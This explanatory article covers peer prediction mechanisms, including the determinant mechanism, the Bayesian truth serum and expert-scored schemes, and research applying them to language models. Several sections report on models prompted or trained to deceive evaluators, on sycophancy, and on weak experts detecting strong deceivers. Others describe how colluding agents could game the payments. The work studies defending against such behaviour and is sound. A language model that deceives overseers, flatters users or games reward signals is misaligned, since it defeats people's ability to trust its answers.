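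Honesty maximizes a checker's average payment. Let h be the probability that she says "flawed" after seeing "flawed", minus the probability that she says it after seeing "sound". An honest checker has h = 1, one who reports half the flaws she sees has h = 0.5, and one whose reports don't depend on what she sees has h = 0. Her strategy multiplies the determinant by h, so it multiplies the average payment by h², which is never more than 1. The peer's strategy contributes a factor of the same kind, which the checker can't change. With more than two answers, h is the determinant of the table of her reporting probabilities and still lies between −1 and 1.

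The determinant also reflects how good the checkers are. It equals 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, where 0.2 and 0.8 are the shares of flawed and sound documents. Each 0.6 is a checker's chance of seeing "flawed" in a flawed document minus her chance of seeing it in a sound one. For a better checker, who catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound documents, this difference is 0.8, so against the same peer she earns (0.8 / 0.6)² = 1.78 times as much on average. Kong proves that, with at least three informative agents whose signals are independent given the truth, average payments rank the agents in the same order as scoring them against an answer key would.

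With only four documents, the payments are very noisy. Each group has two documents, and its determinant is zero unless each checker calls one flawed and the other sound. In the checking example, honest checkers earn nothing 97% of the time, gain a point 2.1% of the time and lose a point 0.7% of the time, for an average of 0.013. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that a constant answer always scores zero, whereas honesty can score below zero by chance. Someone who dislikes losses might therefore prefer the constant answer.

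Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use the determinant mechanism to reward language models that judge whether another model's answers are correct. They write that the payment is always non-negative, which is true of the average payment but not of every individual one.

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues reduce the noise with a version that doesn't depend on the order of the questions (*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, 2026). For four documents, this means averaging over all three ways of dividing them into pairs. In the checking example, the standard deviation of the payment falls from 0.167 to 0.127. They also study which other payments have the same two properties: independent reports earn zero on average, and garbling never helps. For yes-or-no answers and a fixed number of questions, no useful payment of this kind exists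 with three questions or fewer. With four or five, the determinant payment is the only one, apart from rescaling. With six or more, there are others.

Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, explains where such limits come from. With a fixed number of questions, the average of any payment is a polynomial in the joint probabilities, and its degree is at most the number of questions. Shannon's formula isn't a polynomial because it contains a logarithm, so no such payment can equal it on average. For C possible answers, every polynomial with the right properties contains the square of the determinant, so at least 2C questions are needed.

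This creates a problem when there are three or more answers. Suppose checkers may also say "unsure", and an unsure checker's expectations about her peer are exactly halfway between those of a checker who saw "flawed" and one who saw "sound". The determinant is then zero, so honest reports earn no more than random ones, even though the checkers' reports are related. No other payment of this kind avoids the problem. If one agent gives one to five stars while the other answers yes or no, the agent with five options must earn zero on average whatever she does.

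### What "dominantly truthful" means

Kong calls the determinant mechanism dominantly truthful, meaning that no strategy earns an agent more on average than honesty, whatever strategies her peers use. If she also believes that at least one informative peer is honest, honesty pays strictly more than any strategy except relabelling the answers. A peer is informative if the matrix of the joint distribution of his signals and hers has a nonzero determinant. This strict condition rules out a flat fee, which would satisfy the first condition.

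A strategy here is a single rule for turning signals into reports, which an agent must apply separately to every question. The questions must also be similar, meaning that each question's signals are drawn from the same joint distribution, independently of the other questions' signals. The agents needn't agree on what that distribution is.

An agent who sees the whole batch before answering might not treat each question separately. A student grading essays might avoid failing all of them. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows that honesty is still a best response, even compared with strategies that depend on the whole batch, if every peer applies a single rule to each question. Otherwise, the guarantee fails. In Frongillo's example, two agents answer four questions with "high" or "low". They always receive the same signal, which is equally likely to be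 high or low. If both are honest, each earns a quarter of a point on average. But if one ignores the questions and answers high, low, high, low, the other earns zero on average by being honest and a full point by copying the pattern.

The separate random orders in Kong's algorithm make such a pattern harder to coordinate. But two agents who see the whole batch could still sort the documents by title and apply the pattern to the sorted list.

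Relabelling means swapping the answers consistently, for example by saying "sound" after seeing "flawed" and "flawed" after seeing "sound". This gives h = −1, so h² = 1, the same as for honest reporting. A single checker can therefore swap her answers without losing anything, even when all her peers are honest. Any small outside interest in a particular verdict could lead her to do so.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove a related limit that applies more widely. In certain settings, no truthful mechanism that works without the prior can pay more when everyone reports honestly than when everyone relabels, because relabelled reports look the same as honest reports from a population whose signals have the opposite meanings. A principal who knows that most documents are sound would notice if most were reported as flawed. If flawed and sound documents were equally common, then to detect relabelling the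 principal would need a few documents whose condition is already known.

### The source, the target and the expert

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, need only one question. A third agent supplies the forecasts that the principal computes from the prior in Miller and colleagues' mechanism:

1. Two agents, the source and the target, answer the question privately.
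2. The expert forecasts the target's answer.
3. The expert sees the source's answer and forecasts the target's answer again.
4. The source earns log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The source is thus paid for how much her answer improved the forecast. The logarithmic scoring rule rewards the expert for making both forecasts honestly. The agents can take turns in the three roles, so each also earns something as a source.

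In the checking example, the expert at first gives a probability of 0.22 to the target saying "flawed". If the source says "flawed", the expert raises this to 0.482. The source then earns ln(0.482 / 0.22) = 0.784 if the target says "flawed", and loses 0.409 if the target says "sound". Her average payments, with an honest target and expert, are:

| | Source reports honestly | Source lies |
|---|---|---|
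| Source saw "flawed" | 0.166 | −0.150 |
| Source saw "sound" | 0.017 | −0.235 |

The source can't influence the expert's first forecast, so subtracting its logarithm doesn't change which answer is best for the source. The subtraction also stops the source from earning anything when the target is already predictable. If everyone always says "sound", the expert is certain both before and after seeing the source's answer, and the source earns zero.

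The honest payments, weighted by how often each signal occurs, average 0.050, which equals the Shannon mutual information between the two reports. No fixed number of questions is enough to estimate this quantity from reports without bias, but here the principal doesn't have to estimate the probabilities because the expert states them.

Schoenebeck and Yu prove that it is an equilibrium for all three agents to be honest, and that every other equilibrium pays the group less unless the agents merely relabel their answers. Unlike in the determinant mechanism, a source who relabels alone is penalised, because the expert takes her answer at face value. But honesty isn't a dominant strategy, because the source's incentive to be honest depends on having an honest target and a competent, honest expert. The proof also assumes that all three have a common prior.

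The advantage is that the questions needn't be similar. Schoenebeck and Yu describe a reviewer who likes a paper but thinks its topic is unpopular. A mechanism that uses papers on all topics to learn how reviewers' ratings are related would mispredict the ratings of this paper, but an expert who knows the field can take the topic into account. They also describe a version that pays the target instead of the source, and show that the Bayesian truth serum can be understood the same way.

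### Using a language model as the expert

Language models make this scheme practical for long written answers because a model can assign a probability to any text. In the version by Qiu and colleagues, several models answer the same question, and the algorithm uses each pair of answers as source and target. A separate model, the expert, computes the probability of the target twice, once given the source and once without it. The algorithm adds the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities to the source's score. With n answers and m experts, it makes n²m comparisons for each question.

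The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. It has to detect when one answer makes another more likely, but it doesn't have to identify the right answer. Qiu and colleagues argue that this favours informed sources, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often predict others' mistakes, while those who fail to solve it can't reconstruct the better answer.

Because the score covers the whole text, however, a source might also raise it by imitating the peers' wording or layout, the kind of unhelpful overlap that Robertson and Koyejo warn about. Their own method doesn't use text probabilities, which some AI companies don't make available. Instead, a model classifies whether two responses concern the same source material, such as a document to be summarised. The score is the share of matching pairs classified correctly plus the share of mismatched pairs classified correctly,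 minus one. It averages zero when the model can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, including when the responses carry no information about their source material.

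## Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers more common than predicted

Miller and colleagues' mechanism goes wrong if the principal misjudges how often documents are flawed. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed getting the missing information from the agents. Each agent answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer it. The principal pays more for answers that are more common than the agents predicted.

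Prelec designed the serum for surveys about opinions, tastes and private behaviour, where only the respondent knows the right answer. Researchers have since applied it more widely, and MIT's laboratory page *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists projects on artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

### Two questions and two scores

Suppose the principal asks a large crowd of checkers whether a document is flawed, and what percentage of checkers will say that it is. Each answer receives an information score:

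ln (actual share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. The information score is positive if the answer is more common than predicted and negative if less common. Everyone who gives the same answer gets the same score.

Each agent also receives a prediction score:

Σ xₖ ln (yₖ / xₖ)

Here the sum runs over the possible answers, xₖ is the actual share of answer k, and yₖ is the share this agent predicted. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, adjusted so that a perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. The principal adds the two scores for each agent. If both scores have the same weight, the agents' totals sum to zero.

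In the checking example, honest checkers who saw "flawed" predict that 48.2% of the crowd will say "flawed", and those who saw "sound" predict 14.6%. The actual share is 70% for a flawed document and 10% for a sound one. The information scores are therefore:

| | Document is flawed | Document is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share saying "flawed" | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Predicted share saying "flawed" | 0.337 | 0.165 |
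| Information score for "flawed" | 0.73 | −0.50 |
| Actual share saying "sound" | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Predicted share saying "sound" | 0.602 | 0.812 |
| Information score for "sound" | −0.70 | 0.10 |

A checker who saw "flawed" puts the probability of a flaw at 0.636, so she expects a score of 0.636 × 0.73 − 0.364 × 0.50 = 0.28 for reporting "flawed" and −0.41 for reporting "sound". A checker who saw "sound" expects 0.04 for honesty and −0.40 for lying. Unlike under output agreement, then, a checker who saw "flawed" does better by reporting it.

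### Why agents expect their own answer to beat the prediction

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the idea with the example of asking people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. Those who have tend to think it more common than those who haven't. Psychologists have found the same pattern in dozens of studies. In the first, from 1977, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many others would agree to do it than those who weren't. It is reasonable for people to learn something from their own answer, since it is a sample of one from the population, but psychologists at first treated the pattern as a self-centred mistake and called it "false consensus".

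A checker who saw "flawed" expects 48% of the crowd to say "flawed". She knows that checkers who saw "sound" will predict a much lower figure, so she expects the average prediction to be about 31%. A checker who saw "sound" expects 85% to say "sound" and the average prediction to be about 80%. Each therefore expects her own answer to be more common than predicted, even if she expects to be in the minority.

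A result of Prelec's makes this exact, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) restates it as part of a theory for language models. In a large, honest crowd, the information score equals the average change in the logarithm of the probability that peers would give to the document's true condition if they heard the checker's answer. If the document is flawed and the checker says so, a peer who also saw a flaw would raise his probability of a flaw from 0.636 to 0.925, and a peer who saw none would raise his from 0.077 to 0.368. These peers make up 70% and 30% of the crowd, so the logarithm rises by 0.73 on average, the figure in the table. The checker therefore receives the same payment as she would from a logarithmic scoring rule applied to the truth, even though nobody tells the principal the truth.

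The crowd must be large enough that its answers reveal the document's condition and one checker's report doesn't affect the shares. The other checkers must be honest, and all must start from a common prior, so that everyone who saw the same thing makes the same prediction. Honesty is then an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. If everyone says "sound" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100% and everyone earns zero. Real respondents also fit the theory only loosely. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that people who give the same answer often make very different predictions.

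### Versions for small groups

Prelec's paper included a formula for finite groups, but the formula can reward lying if the group is too small. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three agents who each receive a high or a low signal. An agent who receives a high signal expects a total score of −0.45 for honesty and 0.30 for lying. In a very large group with the same prior, she would expect 0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying.

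With three agents, the actual share in each comparison is calculated from only one other agent's answer. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the formula adds one imaginary answer of each kind, so the share can only be one third or two thirds. The agent predicts that 76% of agents will receive a high signal, so her honest answer of "high" looks less common than predicted even if the other agent also says "high", because the recorded share is then only 67%. The number of agents needed to avoid this problem depends on the prior, which the principal doesn't know.

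Witkowski and Parkes's own version works with three or more agents, but only for questions with two answers:

1. Each agent gives an answer and a prediction, as before.
2. To score the first agent, the principal takes a second agent's prediction and moves it up if the first said "flawed" and down if she said "sound". The size of the move is the prediction's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
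3. The principal scores the adjusted prediction against a third agent's answer with the quadratic rule, and scores the first agent's own prediction the same way.

If the second checker predicted 0.482, the adjusted prediction is 0.964 or 0, and if he predicted 0.146, it is 0.292 or 0. With honest peers, a checker who saw "flawed" expects 0.732 from this part of the payment if she says so and 0.518 if she says "sound". A checker who saw "sound" expects 0.854 for honesty and 0.794 for lying. This works because a checker who saw a flaw has information the second checker lacked, and given that information, his prediction is too low. Raising it brings it closer to what both signals together imply than lowering it would, and the quadratic rule gives the closer forecast a higher expected score. The payments can't be negative, whereas a single prediction of 0% or 100% can produce a score of minus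 infinity under Prelec's formula.

Under the Peer Truth Serum, agents give answers but no predictions. An agent who matches a peer earns 1/R, where R is the share of that answer across many similar questions, and otherwise earns nothing. A checker who saw "flawed" expects 0.482 / 0.22 = 2.19 for reporting "flawed" and 0.518 / 0.78 = 0.66 for reporting "sound". One who saw "sound" expects 1.09 for reporting it honestly and 0.66 for lying. Matching on a rare answer earns more, which corrects output agreement's bias towards common answers.

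### Versions that are easier to explain

Lehmann sees more promise in versions that participants can understand. In a Bayesian market, which Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, an agent buys or sells an asset whose value equals the share of agents who buy it. Suppose buying means reporting a flaw and the price is 0.35. A checker who saw a flaw expects 48% of the crowd to buy, so she buys, while one who saw none expects only 15% to buy and sells. The principal still has to choose a price between the two expectations, and the market works only for yes-or-no questions.

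Choice-matching pairs the unverifiable question with one the principal can check. Agents earn points for their own accuracy on the checkable question and for the accuracy of everyone who gave the same unverifiable answer. In Lehmann's example, the first question is how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100, and the second is whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. A sceptic does best to give the same answer as other sceptics on the first question because she expects them to forecast the milestone well. But the two questions must be related in the way the principal assumes. In a Warsaw study that paired support for solar panels with donations to reforestation, only 54% of people surveyed thought the two were positively related, and 25% thought they were negatively related.

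### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used the same two questions to combine people's answers. Their "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. The rule involves no payments, so it relies on people answering honestly without giving them an incentive to do so.

Suppose checkers catch only 40% of flaws instead of 70%. Most of them would then say "sound" for any document, so a majority vote would miss every flaw. But when a document is flawed, honest checkers predict on average that 19% will say "flawed", and 40% do. When it is sound, they predict 15%, and 10% do. In both cases, the surprisingly popular answer, meaning the one given more often than predicted, is right.

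In Prelec, Seung and McCoy's tests, the rule gave the right answer more often than a majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence. According to Lehmann, a later study found no significant advantage over either, and three others found that the rule did little better than simpler methods. In several of these experiments, the participants barely beat chance, so they had little knowledge for any rule to combine.

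### Do people become more honest?

Weaver and Prelec tested the serum by asking people which names, products and technical terms they recognised. A third of the items were inventions, so claiming to recognise one was a sign of dishonesty or carelessness. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the serum group competed for $25 prizes that went to the third with the highest scores. In the second, with 117 people, the payment depended directly on the score for each item. Some participants also received a bonus for every item they claimed to recognise, 10 cents in the first experiment and 25 in the second. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise:

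| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No serum, no bonus | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for each item | 42% | 55% |
| Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

The serum barely lowered recognition of real items, so people weren't just denying everything. Honesty also earned them more money. In the second experiment, people in the last group averaged 35 cents an item, while someone in that group who claimed to know every item would have averaged 8. The serum worked less well on a few invented items. For example, 43% of the serum group claimed to know *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, a plausible-sounding film that doesn't exist. Weaver and Prelec think many of them honestly believed it was real.

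Another experiment compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups earned 15 cents for every item they claimed to know. The serum group claimed to know 21% of the invented items, and the oath group 52%.

In the last experiment, people voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. The share in favour was 44% when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical and used the serum. The four groups had only 114 people in total, so these percentages are rough, but the gap between the binding and hypothetical votes was statistically significant and the serum appeared to remove it. In an earlier study by Barrage and Lee (2010), the serum had a smaller effect. Averaged over two causes, 40% voted to donate when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% under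 the serum. Warning people beforehand that they tend to overstate their generosity worked as well as the serum.

### The payment or the promise?

Lehmann objects that nearly all these studies tested the researchers' assurances rather than the serum itself. The researchers told participants that they would earn the most by being honest, but didn't teach them how the serum works. Weaver and Prelec also told them that an MIT professor had invented the method and published it in *Science*. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it should work equally well if the researchers never calculate a score. The assurance may also be false, because honesty earns the most only if the other participants are honest and the theory's assumptions hold.

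The donation vote supports his objection. Votes in favour were more common than predicted, so they scored 0.35 under the serum, while votes against scored −0.10. The group that had only read about the serum couldn't know this, since each person voted once and had seen no earlier scores. Experience of the payments therefore can't explain why they voted more like the people whose money was at stake.

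Frank and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two effects in an experiment that Lehmann reviews. They asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid extra for reports of heads and high numbers. Telling participants that an algorithm could detect honesty reduced the exaggeration, but showing them their scores as they went along reduced it little further. Coin flips are a poor test of the serum itself, however, because everybody already knows how often coins land heads, so people learn nothing about others' answers from their own flips.

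Weaver and Prelec had anticipated this problem. In their second experiment, participants saw the payment for each answer as soon as they had given it. Among those who also earned the recognition bonus, the rate of claiming to know invented items fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items. In the third experiment, Weaver and Prelec dropped the promise and told the 27 participants only that their pay depended on their own responses and those of earlier participants. Over the whole survey, these participants claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the earlier serum group. By the last quarter of the survey, they claimed to know fewer than either group.

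Lehmann accepts this third experiment as evidence about the serum itself. It shows that people can learn from the payments alone that honesty pays. But it had only 27 participants, and their payments were based on fixed scores from the second experiment, whose participants had read that honesty pays. The 27 people couldn't affect one another's payments, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group would settle on honesty without being told that it pays.

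The promise doesn't always work either. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages, and found no difference between the serum and a flat fee. When they selected an answer in advance, the serum made people slightly more likely to change it. One study found that the serum changed answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. In a survey of energy experts, the scores looked wrong. Forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% earned high scores, while a forecast of 26–50% earned a negative one. The theory's assumptions evidently didn't hold there, and honest experts could have lost by trusting the promise.

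After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding unverifiable answers, Lehmann doesn't recommend any of them for practical use yet. He finds the evidence sparse and weak, mainly because most of the mechanisms are too complicated to explain, and people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. He also argues that a mechanism has to do better than paying people a flat fee to answer, which often works well. The most convincing test he found is of peer betting, a relative of the Bayesian market. The researchers explained the payments in full without hinting that honesty was best. Participants in peer betting did more unpaid work to gather information than those on a flat fee, but less than those paid for being right.

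A mechanism that is hard to explain is less of a problem when training a language model, because the model, like the participants in the third experiment, doesn't need to understand the formula.

### The serum and language models

The first work to apply the idea to language models used no incentives. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, scored each possible answer by dividing the probability the model assigned it after the question by the probability the model assigned it after a bare question mark. Asked which Dutch city houses the government, a model may lean towards Amsterdam because Amsterdam appears so often in its training data. The division corrects for this and favours The Hague. With GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions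 that often draw popular misconceptions as answers. Both models are now very old, and the questions suited a method that discounts familiar answers. The method didn't help on some categories of question.

In August 2026, Mytsyk and colleagues used the serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In each training step, the model read a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion about the answer, and produced 64 responses. Each response gave an answer and a percentage prediction. The researchers calculated each response's serum score from the other responses in the group, so they didn't need an answer key. They then adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

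To apply Prelec's theory, they make three assumptions:

1. Each response behaves like an agent with a private signal, drawn from the model's honest beliefs. All the responses share a prior, but none of them knows exactly how the others will answer.
2. Each signal carries some information about the others.
3. Sycophancy affects only the answer. With some fixed probability a response repeats the user's opinion, and otherwise it reports its signal.

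The third assumption matches many of the responses, in which the model reasoned to one conclusion and then gave the opposite answer. The first assumption fits less well, because the 64 responses come from one set of weights and differ because text generation is random, not because they draw on different information.

Given these assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that an honest prediction scores highest, whatever answer it accompanies. In a large enough group, an honest answer also scores higher on average than a sycophantic one, even if many of the other responses are sycophantic. If all the responses follow the same rule, their average information score can't exceed what honesty would give them, although always reporting the opposite of their signals gives the same score.

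The second result holds on average across questions but can fail on a particular one. Suppose 90% of the model's honest answers agree with the user, but the predicted split is even. Always agreeing then earns 0.59, while honest answers average 0.37. This does little harm, since the model mostly agrees with the user anyway. More importantly, the theorems only compare rewards and don't prove that training on those rewards reduces sycophancy.

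In the main test, the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others, asking each test question with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the opinion was included and fell by two percentage points when it wasn't. Fine-tuning on correctly labeled examples did slightly better, reducing the changes to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute, so the serum makes sense only where labels are scarce.

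The same model trained with other rewards gave these results:

| Reward | Change in how often the opinion altered the answer (points) |
|---|---|
| Full serum | −19 |
| Information score only | +24 |
| Prediction score only | −14 |
| Correct answers, from a key | −18 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 |
| Witkowski and Parkes's version | +11 |
| The same, with a fixed total payment | 0 |

Some of this fits the theory. Without the prediction score, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. But the prediction score alone still removed most of the sycophancy, even though it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, but they raise the possibility that the instructions caused part of the reduction, since the prompt stated that answers more common than expected would be rewarded. That would be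 a version of Lehmann's objection, with a language model as the participant.

Witkowski and Parkes's version has the strongest guarantee for small groups, but it made the model more sycophantic. Both rewards that give rarer answers a higher score worked, so Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that this feature matters more than the equilibrium guarantee. A simpler explanation, which they also offer, is that Witkowski and Parkes's version scores each response against only two others, so its rewards are much noisier.

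The result didn't carry over well to other models. On the same test, sycophancy rose by one to three points in small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It fell by nine points in Phi-3, but only after the researchers used the answer key to choose a version from before the model collapsed onto one answer. In a second test, where a user pushed back over five turns, all five models held their position for longer, three of them significantly. Each experiment ran only once. The predictions also differed slightly from those in the theorems, because the prompt asked what percentage of people would say "true" but the score compared this figure with the model's own 64 responses.

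The reward favours whatever the model already believes. SmolLM3 became more accurate because most of its beliefs were correct and it had been abandoning them under pressure. Mytsyk and colleagues note that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the same training would preserve the error.

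## What experiments with peer prediction on language models have found

Qiu and colleagues tested their version of peer prediction, in which a language model serves as the expert, on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and a typical answer was several hundred words long. Most of those words were reasoning, so the score depended more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

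In a talk, Qiu and colleagues used a puzzle to show how predictions can reveal who is better informed. How many full turns does a circle of radius 1 make when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is three, the ratio of the radii, but the right answer is four because going around the larger circle adds one. Even the person who set the puzzle for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in 1982 got it wrong. Someone who knows the right answer can guess that many others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect others to say four.

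Before each prediction, the expert received three earlier questions with the target's answers, as examples of how the target tends to answer. When the expert received the source's answer to the new question, it also received the source's answers to the earlier three.

### Training with a very small expert

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and told one of them to give false but convincing answers. The expert, SmolLM-135M, had about one sixtieth as many parameters as each participant. The researchers first damaged a model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it with direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to produce the preferred one. In each of the 120,000 pairs they used, the preferred answer was the one with the higher peer prediction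 score.

This training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Training on preferences chosen by a model that graded the answers directly restored less of it, even when the grader was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times the size of the expert.

The result shows that a very weak expert can provide a useful training signal. But the expert scored a fixed collection of answers, so the damaged model could not try new ones and learn which fooled the expert. Qiu and colleagues conclude that peer prediction is robust to optimization pressure, but this experiment applied very little of it. In addition, three of the four participants were honest, so preferring the higher-scoring answer often meant preferring an honest answer to a deceptive one.

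The same training hardly changed an undamaged Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can undo deliberate damage, but not that it can make an ordinary model more truthful. The models were also small by current standards.

### Weak experts and strong deceivers

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones without any training. In each test, the participants were copies of one model with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and differed only in whether their prompt asked for honesty or deception. The experts had 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

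Models that graded the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. It also worked better with more participants, and usually with more experts.

To explain this, Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. An informant has little to teach a juror who can work out the answer alone. When the juror has to rely on the informant, honest testimony helps much more and false testimony does much more harm, so the gap between the scores of honest and false testimony grows.

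A more detailed test only partly supports this explanation. It paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

| Expert | Qwen 7B participants | Qwen 3B participants | Qwen 1.5B participants | Qwen 0.5B participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 79% | 80% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 80% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
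| Qwen 1.5B | 77% | 75% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen 3B | 44% | 54% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 75% | 81% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 65% | 67% | 58% |

With the 0.5B and 1.5B experts, detection improves steadily as the participants get larger. The 3B expert does worst against the largest participants, and the highest figure in the table comes from an expert almost five times the size of the participants. The smallest experts do well here, but the size gap alone doesn't predict how well an expert will do.

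In most of these tests, researchers prompted a model to deceive, then used a second prompt to remove any passage in which it admitted that its answer was false. Such answers may be easier to detect than those of a model that has learned to deceive. Qiu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the question-answering model from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which had learned to mislead evaluators during ordinary training on human feedback. They used Llama-2-7B, the model it was built from, as its honest counterpart. Weak experts again did better than strong ones. This is the most realistic test of the method so far, but it covers only one deceptive model, and that model had learned to persuade people who were checking its answers rather than to raise a peer prediction score.

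The pattern also held when the participants came from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with an honest and a deceptive version of each. This addresses another worry, which was that the scores might only measure similarity, since honest copies of one model write similar answers.

### Does a higher score mean a better answer?

An honest participant can still be wrong, so a score that detects deception may not detect mistakes. Qiu and colleagues calculated the correlation between scores and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared peer prediction with a method based on consistency and with direct grading by a judge of the same size as the expert:

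| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction with a 0.5B expert did slightly better than direct grading by a 3B judge, but the 7B judge did best. With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer prediction scores than right ones. The juror explanation doesn't account for this, because an expert that learns little from the source should give scores unrelated to correctness.

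The use of a right-or-wrong outcome explains little of the low correlation, though Qiu and colleagues say that correlations between such an outcome and a continuous score are always low. If the scores followed a bell curve, and every answer in the upper half were right and every one in the lower half wrong, the correlation would still be about 0.8.

The choice of expert therefore matters a great deal. The paper recommends trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible, but the method still needs some labelled data, and the developer has to assume that the expert that works best on checkable questions will also work best on uncheckable ones.

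Average scores follow accuracy more closely. When Qiu and colleagues averaged each model's results within each domain, the overall correlation between score and accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Part of the positive correlation may exist because larger models both score higher and answer more questions correctly. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better in the sciences because the agents' expectations differ less there. But scientific and mathematical questions are also the ones developers can most often check by other means.

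In the talk, Qiu and colleagues listed a comparison between peer prediction and debate among the questions for future research.

### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen and colleagues use the determinant mechanism to improve answers without changing any model's weights. One model, the generator, answers a batch of eight questions. Three other models, the discriminators, each judge every answer correct or incorrect, and the mechanism scores their verdicts. An algorithm called online mirror descent then adjusts the probability of each verdict, raising it if that would increase the score. After ten rounds, an answer counts as correct if most of the discriminators judge it correct.

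The discriminators had about 7 billion parameters each. The table compares the final majority verdict with the best of four other methods, which also took a majority vote among these models, and with the most accurate single discriminator before the game. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Question set | Best other method | Best single discriminator | Peer Elicitation Game |
|---|---|---|---|
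| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

Chen and colleagues report gains of more than 10% on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Compared with using the best discriminator, the gains are 4 and 8 percentage points. On GPQA, which has four-option questions, every method scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

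Chen and colleagues also prove that the discriminators' policies (the probabilities with which they give each verdict) converge to a unique equilibrium in which all of them are honest. But the determinant mechanism also has equilibria in which all the discriminators swap "correct" and "incorrect", or always say "correct".

The theorem excludes these cases by confining the policies to a neighbourhood of a reference policy, and the paper's example of one is truthful reporting. It also assumes that payments are concave near the truthful policy, meaning that their graph curves downwards like a hilltop. The discriminators thus start close to honesty and can't move far from it. The theorem shows that honest discriminators would stay honest, but not that dishonest ones would become honest.

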